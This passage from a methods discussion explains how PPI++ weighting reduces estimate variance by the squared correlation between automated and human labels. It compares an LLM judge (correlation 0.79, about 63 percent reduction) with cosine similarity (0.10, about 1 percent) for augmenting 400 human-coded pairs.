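Cosine similarity could replace the judge in these methods, but a score that correlates weakly with human labels would barely improve the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a weight that reduces the influence of automated labels when they predict human labels badly. With the best weight and far more automated labels than human ones, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between automated and human labels. In the example with 400 coded answers, the judge's labels have a correlation of 0.79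 with the coders', so the variance falls by about 63 percent. The cosine in the 200-pair example had a within-topic correlation of 0.10, which would reduce the variance by 1 percent. Adding cosine scores for thousands of pairs to 400 human-coded ones would therefore improve the estimate about as much as having humans code four more pairs.
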